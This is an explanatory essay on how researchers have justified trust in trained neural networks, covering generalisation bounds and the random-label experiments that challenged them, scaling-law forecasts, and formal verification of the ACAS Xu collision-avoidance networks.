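# From generalisation bounds to scaling laws, and the return of formal methods to AI safety

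## What it means to trust a trained model

Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of having a person write the rules. The resulting program is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large networks have billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do with a new input. Anyone relying on the network therefore needs another reason for confidence, and researchers' views on what counts as a good reason have changed. They once prized theorems that prove a limit on a model's error on new data. As models grew, developers relied more on measured trends. Since about 2017, part of the AI safety field has been asking for proofs again, with more money and urgency from 2024. Work on theory continued throughout, and the recent work on proofs mostly uses different mathematics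 from the earlier theorems.

### Training error and error on new data

Training starts from a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In the notation of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), one step is θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter) and η is the size of the step. Developers mostly use *stochastic* gradient descent, a variant that needs less computation per step because it estimates the slopes from one example or a small batch at a time. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) describes it as the most widely used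 optimisation method in machine learning. Both versions use only the data in the training set.

In an example from *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. She tastes a sample of papayas and records a verdict on each. Half of all papayas in the example are tasty. A classifier that memorises her sample returns the recorded verdict for any fruit that exactly matches the colour and softness of one she has tasted, and "not tasty" for any other fruit. Its *training error*, the share of training examples it gets wrong, is 0. Its *true error*, the probability that it gets a freshly drawn papaya wrong, is 1/2, because exact matches practically never recur and the classifier therefore rejects nearly every tasty fruit.

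The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the two errors, here 1/2. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, states the relation as an identity: true error equals training error plus generalisation gap. Since gradient descent can usually reduce the training error, the remaining concern is the gap.

A small gap does not make a classifier good, though, because the gap measures only how far the training error is from the true error. A classifier that rejects every papaya, whatever the sample, also has a true error of 1/2, but its training error will be about 1/2 as well, so its gap is close to 0. It is as useless as the memoriser, but the newcomer can see that from its training error.

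Developers estimate the true error by measuring the *test error*, which is the finished model's error on labelled examples kept out of training. For one fixed model and n held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the test error by at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 held-out examples and δ at 5%, this margin is about 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the model. The inequality does not apply to the training examples, because the model depends on them, and the memoriser shows how badly it can fail there. To bound the gap on training data in advance, a theorem has to cover every model that training might have returned.

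All of this assumes that training examples and new cases are independent draws from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, and add that it is not at issue in the puzzle of why large networks generalise. But safety often depends on whether the assumption holds. If the newcomer learns from one season's fruit and shops in the next, or if a trader picks out papayas to fool her classifier, neither her test error nor any bound built on the same assumption applies to the new fruit.

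### Three kinds of assurance

A theorem about a learning procedure addresses whether error will be low on new data from the same source as the training examples. It usually states that, for every possible source, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, the trained model has a generalisation gap of at most ε. The size of ε depends on the number of examples and on the capacity of the class of models, meaning how many different patterns the class can fit. Such a theorem can be proved before any model is trained, but it concerns average error. If a model has a true error of 1%, its mistakes may fall anywhere, including on the inputs where they do the most harm.

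**A fitted trend** is instead used to predict how a larger model will score. A developer trains a series of small models, plots their scores against the computing power used, fits a curve and extends it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known example. GPT-4 is a transformer, a network design from 2017. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how much each token should draw on the others. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token in a document.

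OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, in which L is final loss, C is computing power and a, b and c are constants, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the formula to predict the model's final loss accurately. No theorem supports such a curve. The reason to believe it is that similar curves have held before, and it predicts only a summary score. OpenAI also reported that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and warned that GPT-4 still invented facts.

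A proof about a particular system can show that it never violates a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "for every input in this region, the output is never X". The proof does not cover anything the specification leaves out. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the strongest kind of verification either affirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, an input that breaks it. This kind of guarantee does not depend on how often each input occurs, so an input that turns up once in a billion cases counts as much as a common one.

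### A system that passes one and fails another

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the manoeuvres in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save onboard memory, they tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, the relative directions and the two speeds, and outputs one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

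Earlier certification had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations could prove faults absent, because the networks accept a continuous range of inputs and a fault may lie between the simulated points. They instead proved several properties, including that none of the 42 networks they checked would advise "clear of conflict" in defined situations with the other aircraft directly ahead.

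That still left open whether the aircraft would collide. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) let the networks steer a modelled aircraft second by second. They assumed generous conditions, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight. The system looked good in random simulations. Across 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, with both aircraft at the same altitude, the average batch contained 17 near-collisions (passes within 500 feet), or roughly one in 88,000 encounters. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none.

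An engineer who saw one of those clean batches could correctly claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about two in a million for encounters drawn in the same way. Yet when Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions to the starting positions that lead to them, their search usually found a case in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the path of a faster one behind it, and the network ordered a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

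The networks had a low average failure rate and were proven to satisfy properties of individual outputs, but they still failed a specification about the whole flight. A collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves, which no property of a single output captures. Which result should count for more depends on the use. If real encounters follow the same random distribution as the simulated ones, one near-collision in 88,000 may be an acceptable improvement on flying without the system. If somebody can choose the encounter, the low average gives no protection.

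Later engineering work on the problem still uses the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid design in which a verification tool checks, one region of inputs at a time, whether the network's possible advisories agree with the table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the table exactly instead of using a network, because a network only approximates it.

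A network can also satisfy a property and still be unfit for use. For example, a network that commanded a strong left turn in every situation would satisfy the property about aircraft directly ahead.

### Learning theory is not formal methods

Statistical learning theory and formal methods both prove theorems, but they grew up in different communities, so it is misleading to speak of proof leaving machine learning and then coming back. Statistical learning theory, the source of bounds on the generalisation gap, comes from statistics. Sterkenburg and colleagues credit its fundamental theorem to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. Formal methods come from the part of computer science that uses logic to prove programs and circuits correct, and they were still new to neural networks in the 2010s. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) is a primer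 on the topic, which it places at the intersection of machine learning and automated reasoning.

The term "worst-case" means different things in learning theory and formal verification. Learning theorists call a bound worst-case if it holds even for the worst possible source of data, but the error it limits is still an average over that source. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) uses the term for guarantees from formal verification that a system behaves safely in the most extreme scenario. A learning theorist's worst-case bound can therefore still allow a catastrophe on one input in a thousand. Simon and colleagues describe much current theory of deep learning as favouring accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds.

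Both formal methods and learning theory can give probabilistic guarantees. The workshop report counts such guarantees among the formal ones, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise includes systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability. The two fields differ in what their theorems are about. Learning theory makes claims about a training procedure, assuming the source of data stays the same, whereas formal verification makes claims about a system, given a specification that somebody had to write and, where the system acts on its surroundings, a mathematical description of those surroundings (a *world model*). Either kind of claim can be proved and still mislead if its assumptions are false.

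The two fields sometimes meet. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) uses the proof assistant Lean to check every step in the derivation of a classical bound on the generalisation gap. Rademacher complexity measures the capacity of a class of models by how well it can fit random labels. The check is good evidence that the theorem is correct, but the theorem still limits only average error under the same-source assumption and does not rule out any particular bad output.

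### An outline, 1971 to 2026

The periods overlap heavily. Within about eighteen months in 2015–17, researchers published a new generalisation bound, an experiment that undercut most such bounds and a method for proving properties of individual networks.

- **1971.** Vapnik and Chervonenkis connect a model class's capacity to the reliability of its training error.
- **1998.** Bartlett proves a bound for neural networks that does not depend on their size, a result that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, single out as important.
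- **2015.** *Train faster, generalize better* bounds the gap by the number of training steps.
- **2016.** Zhang and colleagues train the same image network on true and on random labels. It fits both sets perfectly, then scores 85.75% on new images in one case and 9.78%, no better than guessing, in the other.
- **2017.** Katz and colleagues prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The transformer appears in the same year.
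- **2020–23.** Fitted trends become a planning tool for large language models, and OpenAI publishes its forecast of GPT-4's loss.
- **2024.** *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems that carry a quantitative safety guarantee relative to a specification and a world model.
- **2025.** *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas.
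- **2026.** Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, while Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of generalisation lean on the word "simplicity" where the classical theory had a theorem.

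## Theorems that bound error on new data

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model chosen without using the training data, so a generalisation bound has to extend it to every model that training might return. The simplest bound assumes there are finitely many such models.

### Counting the models

Let H be the class of models that training could return, |H| the number of models in it, and n the number of training examples, all drawn independently from one source. Take a single model h from the class before looking at any data. Its training error is then an average of n independent right-or-wrong results, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average misses the true error by more than ε in either direction:

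P(h has a gap above ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Training may pick exactly the model whose training error happens to be the most flattering. The proof therefore needs the probability that any model in the class has a gap above ε. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With |H| models, this gives

P(some model in H has a gap above ε) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2nε²)

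Now set the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable probability of failure. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(2/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class therefore has a gap of at most

ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

*Uniform convergence* means that training error is close to true error for every model in a class at once. This closeness holds however the model was trained, because any model that training produces is in the class.

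The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it can remain useful for large classes. Suppose the newcomer to the island tastes 1,000 papayas and chooses among 1,000 possible rules. With δ at 5%, her gap is at most 7.3 percentage points. If she chooses among a million rules, the limit rises only to 9.4. But the class of every possible rule, which a memoriser needs, is too large for the bound to be useful. If papayas come in N distinguishable kinds, there are 2^N ways to label them, and the bound passes 1 once N is about three times the number of papayas she has tasted.

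### VC dimension

Counting the rules doesn't work for infinite classes, even very simple ones. For example, "tasty if the softness is at most a" gives a different rule for each number a. But on r papayas of different softness, these rules can produce only r + 1 patterns of verdicts, because the verdicts depend only on how many of the papayas have softness at most a.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, built their theory on this second kind of count. Their *growth function* m(r) is the largest number of patterns that a class can produce on r points. They proved that it has only two possible shapes. Either the class can produce all 2^r patterns for every r, or m(r) is at most r^k + 1, where k is the smallest number of points on which some pattern is out of reach. For n of at least 2/ε², they then showed that

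P(some model in the class has a gap above ε) ≤ 4m(2n)e^(−nε²/8)

If m grows only as a fixed power of n, the exponential term eventually shrinks faster than m grows, and the probability goes to zero. The 2n appears because the central step of the proof compares the error on the training sample with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, instead of with the true error. Only these 2n points then matter, and the class can label them in at most m(2n) ways, so the union bound works again.

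The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of points on which it can produce every pattern, or k − 1 in the notation above. It is 1 for the softness rules. The name came later than the results, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis had in draft in July 1966 and announced in a three-page note in 1968. Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that the note already described a uniform law of large numbers as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms", though it did not spell out the idea of capacity.

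For one softness threshold fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 papayas to keep the gap within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. For all thresholds at once, the 1971 inequality requires about 11,500. Part of the increase is needed because the threshold is chosen after seeing the data, and part arises because the proof gives a loose bound.

The theorem also does not bound the time it takes to find a good model. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, made that time part of the definition of learning by asking which classes of concepts a machine can acquire, without being programmed with them, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. This became known as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, because the learned rule must have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. By the end of the 1980s, theorists had connected the two lines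 of work by showing that, ignoring computing time, a class is PAC learnable, whatever the source of the data, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

### Rademacher complexity and margins

VC dimension depends on the hardest arrangement of points anyone could find, even if the real data look nothing like it. Rademacher complexity repairs this by using the actual sample. Give each training input xᵢ a random label σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the model in the class that matches these labels best. For models that output +1 or −1, the complexity is the average, over many random labellings, of

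max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)

The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class of models is 1 if the class can match any labelling of the sample, and 0 if it contains a single model. With probability at least 1 − δ over samples of size n, the true error of every model in the class exceeds its training error by at most this complexity plus 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Suppose the newcomer's 1,000 papayas turn out to be of only ten kinds, with 100 of each, and she allows every possible rule. The VC dimension of that class is infinite if colour and softness can take any value. But a rule must assign the same label to all 100 papayas of a kind, so it cannot match random labels well, and the Rademacher complexity is only about 0.08. This bounds her gap at about 21 percentage points, which is loose but informative.

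The margin addresses another weakness, the dependence on the number of measurements. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and predicts from the sign of the total. With d measurements and an adjustable threshold, its VC dimension is d + 1, so every extra measurement seems to make it less trustworthy. The *margin* on a training example is the size of the total, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction, so a margin is informative only relative to the size of the weights. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same point about neural networks.

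For a classifier without a threshold, let B be the greatest allowed length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and R the greatest length of an input. For a margin γ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2BR/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The bound no longer depends on the number of measurements, so it holds even if there are infinitely many. If B and R are both 1, the margin is 0.1 and there are 50,000 examples, the last two terms add up to 9.5 percentage points.

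### Why support vector machines seemed to settle the matter

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that, in its basic form, minimises the length of its weight list while keeping every training margin at or above 1. Shorter weights at a fixed margin make the theorem's term 2BR/(γ√n) smaller, so the algorithm directly optimises that term. A softer version allows some margins below 1 but penalises them. The encyclopaedia article *Computational learning theory* credits VC theory with leading to the method.

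The method could also use a very large, even infinite, set of measurements derived from the inputs, because a function called a kernel computes everything the algorithm needs without listing them. For some popular kernels, the resulting class has infinite VC dimension, and only the margin explains why the classifier does not simply memorise the training data. The minimisation problem is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

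According to Bottou, the later work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis split the case for a learning method into three questions: whether its models can represent the answer, whether a finite sample is enough to identify a good model, and whether an algorithm can find that model. For support vector machines, there were respectable answers to all three, and the method worked well in practice.

The theory was right about what to control, but its bounds were too loose to separate two good candidates. Practitioners therefore usually chose the kernel and the penalty for margin violations by testing on held-out data.

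### A bound of 1,500%

*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988) bounded the number of examples that a neural network needs in terms of its numbers of weights and nodes. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) restates the result that, for networks of simple on-off units, the VC dimension equals the number of weights up to logarithmic factors. This theory therefore gives no useful guarantee for a network with far more weights than examples.

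The finite-class bound shows how bad the numbers are. It applies to any network on a computer, because a computer stores each parameter with finite precision. One million parameters of 32 bits each make 32 million bits, so there are at most 2^32,000,000 different settings, and ln|H| is at most 32,000,000 × ln 2, or about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, the bound is

√(22,200,000 / 100,000) ≈ 15

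The term ln(2/δ) adds less than 4 to the 22.2 million, so the confidence level has almost no effect on the bound. The theorem guarantees that the network's error rate on new data exceeds its training error by at most about 1,500 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this is true of every network, including one that learned nothing. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. Reducing it to below 100 percentage points would take about 11 million examples, and reducing it to 10 would take about 1.1 billion.

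A vacuous bound is not evidence that the network will do badly, because the derivation is loose in at least two places. The union bound adds up the models' chances of failure as if no two of them ever failed on the same sample, although similar models usually do. The derivation also counts every parameter setting as a separate model, although many settings compute the same function.

Theorists could value the formula while ignoring the number it gave, because the formula divides a measure of capacity by the amount of data, and any smaller valid measure of capacity can replace ln|H|. For example, if a code fixed in advance could describe the trained network in 1,000 bits, the formula would give about 8 percentage points with the same 50,000 examples. In *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky (2021) concedes that bounds covering every model of a given architecture often seem loose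 or insensitive to the data, but he defends the mathematics as a tool that can be used, for example, after compressing a model. Researchers therefore needed to find the right measure of capacity for networks as people train them in practice.

### Small weights

Bartlett had already proposed a candidate in the 1990s. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, observed that existing results asked for the number of examples to grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters, and proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights instead. The conference version, Bartlett (1996), considers networks with l layers of smooth units in which the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most A. If training finds such a network with a small squared error, its error rate on new data is at most an estimate based on that squared error, plus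 a term that shrinks as

(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) × √(log d / n)

Here d is the number of inputs and c is a constant, and the expression leaves out further logarithmic factors. It does not include the number of weights, but it does include depth, and greater depth loosens the bound. Doubling A multiplies the term by 8 in a two-layer network and by 2^55 in a ten-layer one.

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. A network with 32 hidden units fitted the training set perfectly. Adding more units kept reducing the test error, even after the parameters outnumbered the examples, although on the classical view the extra capacity should have increased it. They had added no penalty on large weights, and suggested that the optimisation itself favoured networks with small weights and that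 the number of units was the wrong measure of capacity.

Their 2015 paper worked out what small weights would guarantee. It covers networks of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Define the norm of a layer as the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and assume that the product of the norms over all k layers is at most G. For inputs of length at most R, Neyshabur and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity is at most

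G × 2^(k−1) × R × √(2/n)

The theorem does not depend on the width of the layers, so it applies even to infinitely wide networks. As with linear classifiers, dividing by the margin then gives a bound on the error rate.

For inputs of length 1, 50,000 examples and a norm of 2 in every layer, the upper bound on complexity is 0.05 with two layers, which is useful at a margin of 1. With ten layers, the bound is about 3,300, far worse than the 15 from counting bits in a million-parameter network.

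Better proofs could remove only part of this. The paper also showed that if one limits only the overall size of the weights, the number of examples needed must grow exponentially with depth. The theorem also assumes a network with small weights, and it was still a conjecture, based on experiments, that gradient descent would find one.

### Short training

*Train faster, generalize better*, by Hardt, Recht and Singer, studies the training procedure using *uniform stability*, a notion from earlier work by Bousquet and Elisseeff. A training procedure is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the model's expected loss on any input by at most ε.

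Stability limits the generalisation gap because a training example differs from a new one only in that the model has trained on it. If we replace a training example with another draw from the same source, the removed example becomes a new one, and the model's expected loss on it changes by at most ε. Averaging over all the training examples shows that the expected gap is also at most ε.

To show that stochastic gradient descent is stable, the proof follows two runs that start from the same weights and make the same random choices, on training sets that differ in one example. Suppose first that the loss is convex, that its slope never exceeds L, that the slope changes smoothly (at a rate of at most β), and that the step size α is at most 2/β. When both runs draw the same example, the step cannot push their weights further apart. With probability 1/n they draw the example that differs, and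 the distance grows by at most 2αL. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n, and multiplying by L turns this into a difference in loss:

ε ≤ 2αL²T/n

With L at 1, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes through the data, the gap in expected loss is at most 0.2, however many parameters the model has.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so a step on the same example can now stretch the distance between the runs by a factor of up to 1 + αβ. The proof still works if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the step size at step t is at most c/t, for some constant c. The runs stay identical until they reach the example that differs, which usually takes a while, and by then the steps are small. The resulting bound grows as T^(βc/(βc+1))/n, so training can take somewhat more than n steps before the guarantee is lost. "Train faster, generalize better" could not prove any reasonable stability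 for ordinary gradient descent on such losses, because that method uses every example at every step and the runs can therefore differ from the first step.

They also trained pairs of real networks on data sets that differed in one example. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap, as the convex formula suggests. The distance between the two networks grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, so the bounds were pessimistic. But the networks they trained on small colour photographs used constant step sizes, which the non-convex theorem does not cover.

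The theorems also limit only the expected gap, which is weaker than a limit that holds with high probability. They don't cover momentum, a common technique that adds part of the previous step to the current one. The paper suggested that momentum might even make generalisation worse. Work on that question continued for another decade, up to *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026).

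A deeper difficulty is that uniform stability is defined over all possible training sets, including those with meaningless labels. If a network can fit meaningless labels with the same training steps it needs for real ones, the theorem must give the same bound for both. That bound would have to be very large, because the gap between training and test error is very large on meaningless labels. In 2016, Zhang, Hardt, Recht and colleagues tried fitting standard image networks to meaningless labels in this way.

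## Experiments that the bounds could not explain

### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. Their main network, a small version of Inception, has about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for every training image. It fitted all the random labels, and three other networks fitted at least 99.3% of them. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images made of random noise.

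The result also held on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random training labels, although nobody had tuned it for the task. On new images its accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

In another experiment, each CIFAR-10 label had some chance of being random. The network still fitted every training label, but its test error rose steadily with that chance, reaching the 90% expected from guessing when all the labels were random. A network could therefore learn whatever pattern was left in the labels while memorising the random ones.

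Practitioners train networks with regularisers, which are meant to discourage memorising, but these did not reliably prevent it. With both *weight decay* (a penalty on large weights) and *dropout* (switching off random units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. Only AlexNet failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when weight decay was on. The networks also did well on true labels without regularisers. Removing weight decay and random cropping of the images lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

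The objection to uniform stability therefore applies to any bound that depends only on the class of models and the training procedure, because both were the same for true and random labels. The small Inception network had a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels, so a valid bound cannot be much below 90. The same bound applies to true labels, where it gives almost no information about the actual gap of about 14 points.

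This covers the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks. Counting only the networks that training reaches in practice doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if that smaller class were simple, training error would have to stay close to true error even on random labels, and so would have to be high, but it was close to zero.

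These experiments did not disprove the theorems, and the puzzle of why neural networks generalise was not new. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to Bartlett's 1996 paper and to the 2014 experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it. The 2022 paper found that the puzzle still had no satisfactory explanation six years after Zhang and colleagues' work, despite a great deal of research.

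### Bounds that depend on the trained weights

The argument leaves a way out. A bound can depend on the weights that training actually produced, and those may differ between true and random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky took this route in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). Their theorem has the same shape as the margin bound for linear classifiers: the true error is at most the share of training examples with margin below γ, plus a second term. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that term is

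(B / (γ√n)) × ∏ₖ‖Wₖ‖₂ × (Σₖ (‖Wₖ − Zₖ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wₖ‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2)

Here B is the greatest length of an input, and Wₖ and Zₖ are the trained and initial weights of layer k. The *spectral norm* ‖Wₖ‖₂ is the most that layer k can stretch any input, so the product of these norms over all layers limits how much the network can magnify a small change. The last factor uses another norm, ‖·‖₂,₁, to measure how far training moved the weights. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. The bound should be larger for random labels, and it is if memorising them takes larger weights or leaves smaller margins.

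Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether generalisation bounds shrink when the network gets more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. They stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that runs on different amounts of data were comparable.

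The test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the network made about 63% fewer errors, while the bounds became almost five times as large. The bounds grew because the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms increased roughly in proportion to n, which more than cancelled the √n in the denominator.

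For decades, theorists had accepted bounds that were too large but might still vary in the right way. A bound that moves in the wrong direction, however, can't be tracking whatever makes networks generalise. The older bounds, based on counting parameters, at least shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The newer ones replaced the parameter count with norms of the weights, which introduced a hidden dependence on n into the numerator.

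The exponents are specific to this set-up, though. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), also considers the fairly harmless explanation that margins might be distorted only around the training examples, but finds no strong evidence for it.

### A good classifier with a useless bound

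Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was the problem. To show that it can fail, they constructed a simple linear-classifier example that can be worked out by hand.

Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is D random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D, independently of each other and of the label. D is much larger than n.

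Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example, which adds y times the input to the weights. Over n examples, the signal parts added to the weights all point in the same direction, so the signal weights become 2nu. The noise weights become the sum of the n noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

On a new input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu. Since u has length 1/√n, this equals 4y, which has the correct sign. The new input's noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights, so it adds a random number with mean zero and standard deviation of about √(1024n/D). With 1,000 examples and a million noise measurements, the standard deviation is about 1, while the signal has size 4. The classifier therefore gets fewer than one new input in 10,000 wrong.

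On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise. Multiplying the noise by itself gives about 32, so the total is about 4 + 32 = 36 in the correct direction. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while leaving the signals and labels alone, changes the total to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the flipped data set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence may fail only on a set of samples with total probability δ, and that set must be the same for all classifiers. To keep the bound small, the set would have to contain the flipped version of nearly every sample, but the flipped versions together are as likely as the samples themselves. So for δ up to 1/4, some sample and its flipped version both lie outside the set. The classifier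 trained on that sample has a true error of at most some tiny ε but an error of 1 on the flipped version, so the uniform convergence bound must be at least 1 − ε.

In this example, the uniform convergence bound is still almost 1 even when the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have tiny true errors. Theorists had hoped to make uniform convergence work by narrowing the class in this way, to the models that gradient descent tends to find.

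A similar failure appeared in a trained neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. Its test error fell at a rate of about 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were some 60,000. Its learned boundary ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around each training point. They conjecture that large networks generally learn functions that are simple overall but irregular near the training data.

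The researchers acknowledge limits to their proof. It concerns two-sided bounds, which exclude both a bad classifier looking good on a sample and a good one looking bad. Only the first case matters for safety. A purely one-sided bound would escape the argument, but the researchers knew of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. The result also doesn't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

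### Ranking the measures

Even if a measure gives no useful limit, it may still rank networks correctly, with lower values for those that generalise better. Earlier papers had mostly checked their own measure on a few models. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks (the usual design for images) that they had trained. They systematically varied common training settings to separate measures that might cause good generalisation from those that merely correlate with it. Some measures failed unexpectedly, and others looked promising.

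The promising results depended partly on averaging. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same collection on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It checked whether each measure moved in the same direction as the generalisation error when the training set-up changed. Each of the 24 always moved in the wrong direction for at least one kind of change, a failure that an average over all the changes hides. Some measures were fairly robust on SVHN, holding up in about 90% of cases, but none was robust on both data sets. The full title of *Position* (2025) still describes many generalisation measures for deep learning as fragile.

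An engineer can choose between two networks by comparing their test errors. Generalisation measures were supposed to explain why those errors differ, and a measure that reverses direction under ordinary changes in training does not explain the difference.

### Double descent

Textbooks used to draw test error against model size as a U-shaped curve, because small models miss real patterns, large ones fit noise in the training data, and the best size lies in between. Belkin and colleagues, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), extended the curve to models large enough to fit the training data exactly. Test error follows the U until it peaks near the smallest size that allows an exact fit, then falls again as models grow. They called this *double descent* and found it in two-layer neural networks, in linear models built on random features,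 and in random forests, which combine many decision trees.

Linear models show how this can happen. When each example has as many measurements as there are examples, usually only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and it may need extreme values to fit the noise. With more measurements, there are infinitely many exact fits. Zhang and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, started from zero on a linear model, finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Adding a measurement can never increase that sum, and may reduce it, because the old weights still fit if the new measurement gets a weight of zero.

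Short weights are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues used a method of this kind to fit MNIST exactly, and got weights of length about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they passed the images through a standard filter before fitting, the length rose to 390 and the error halved.

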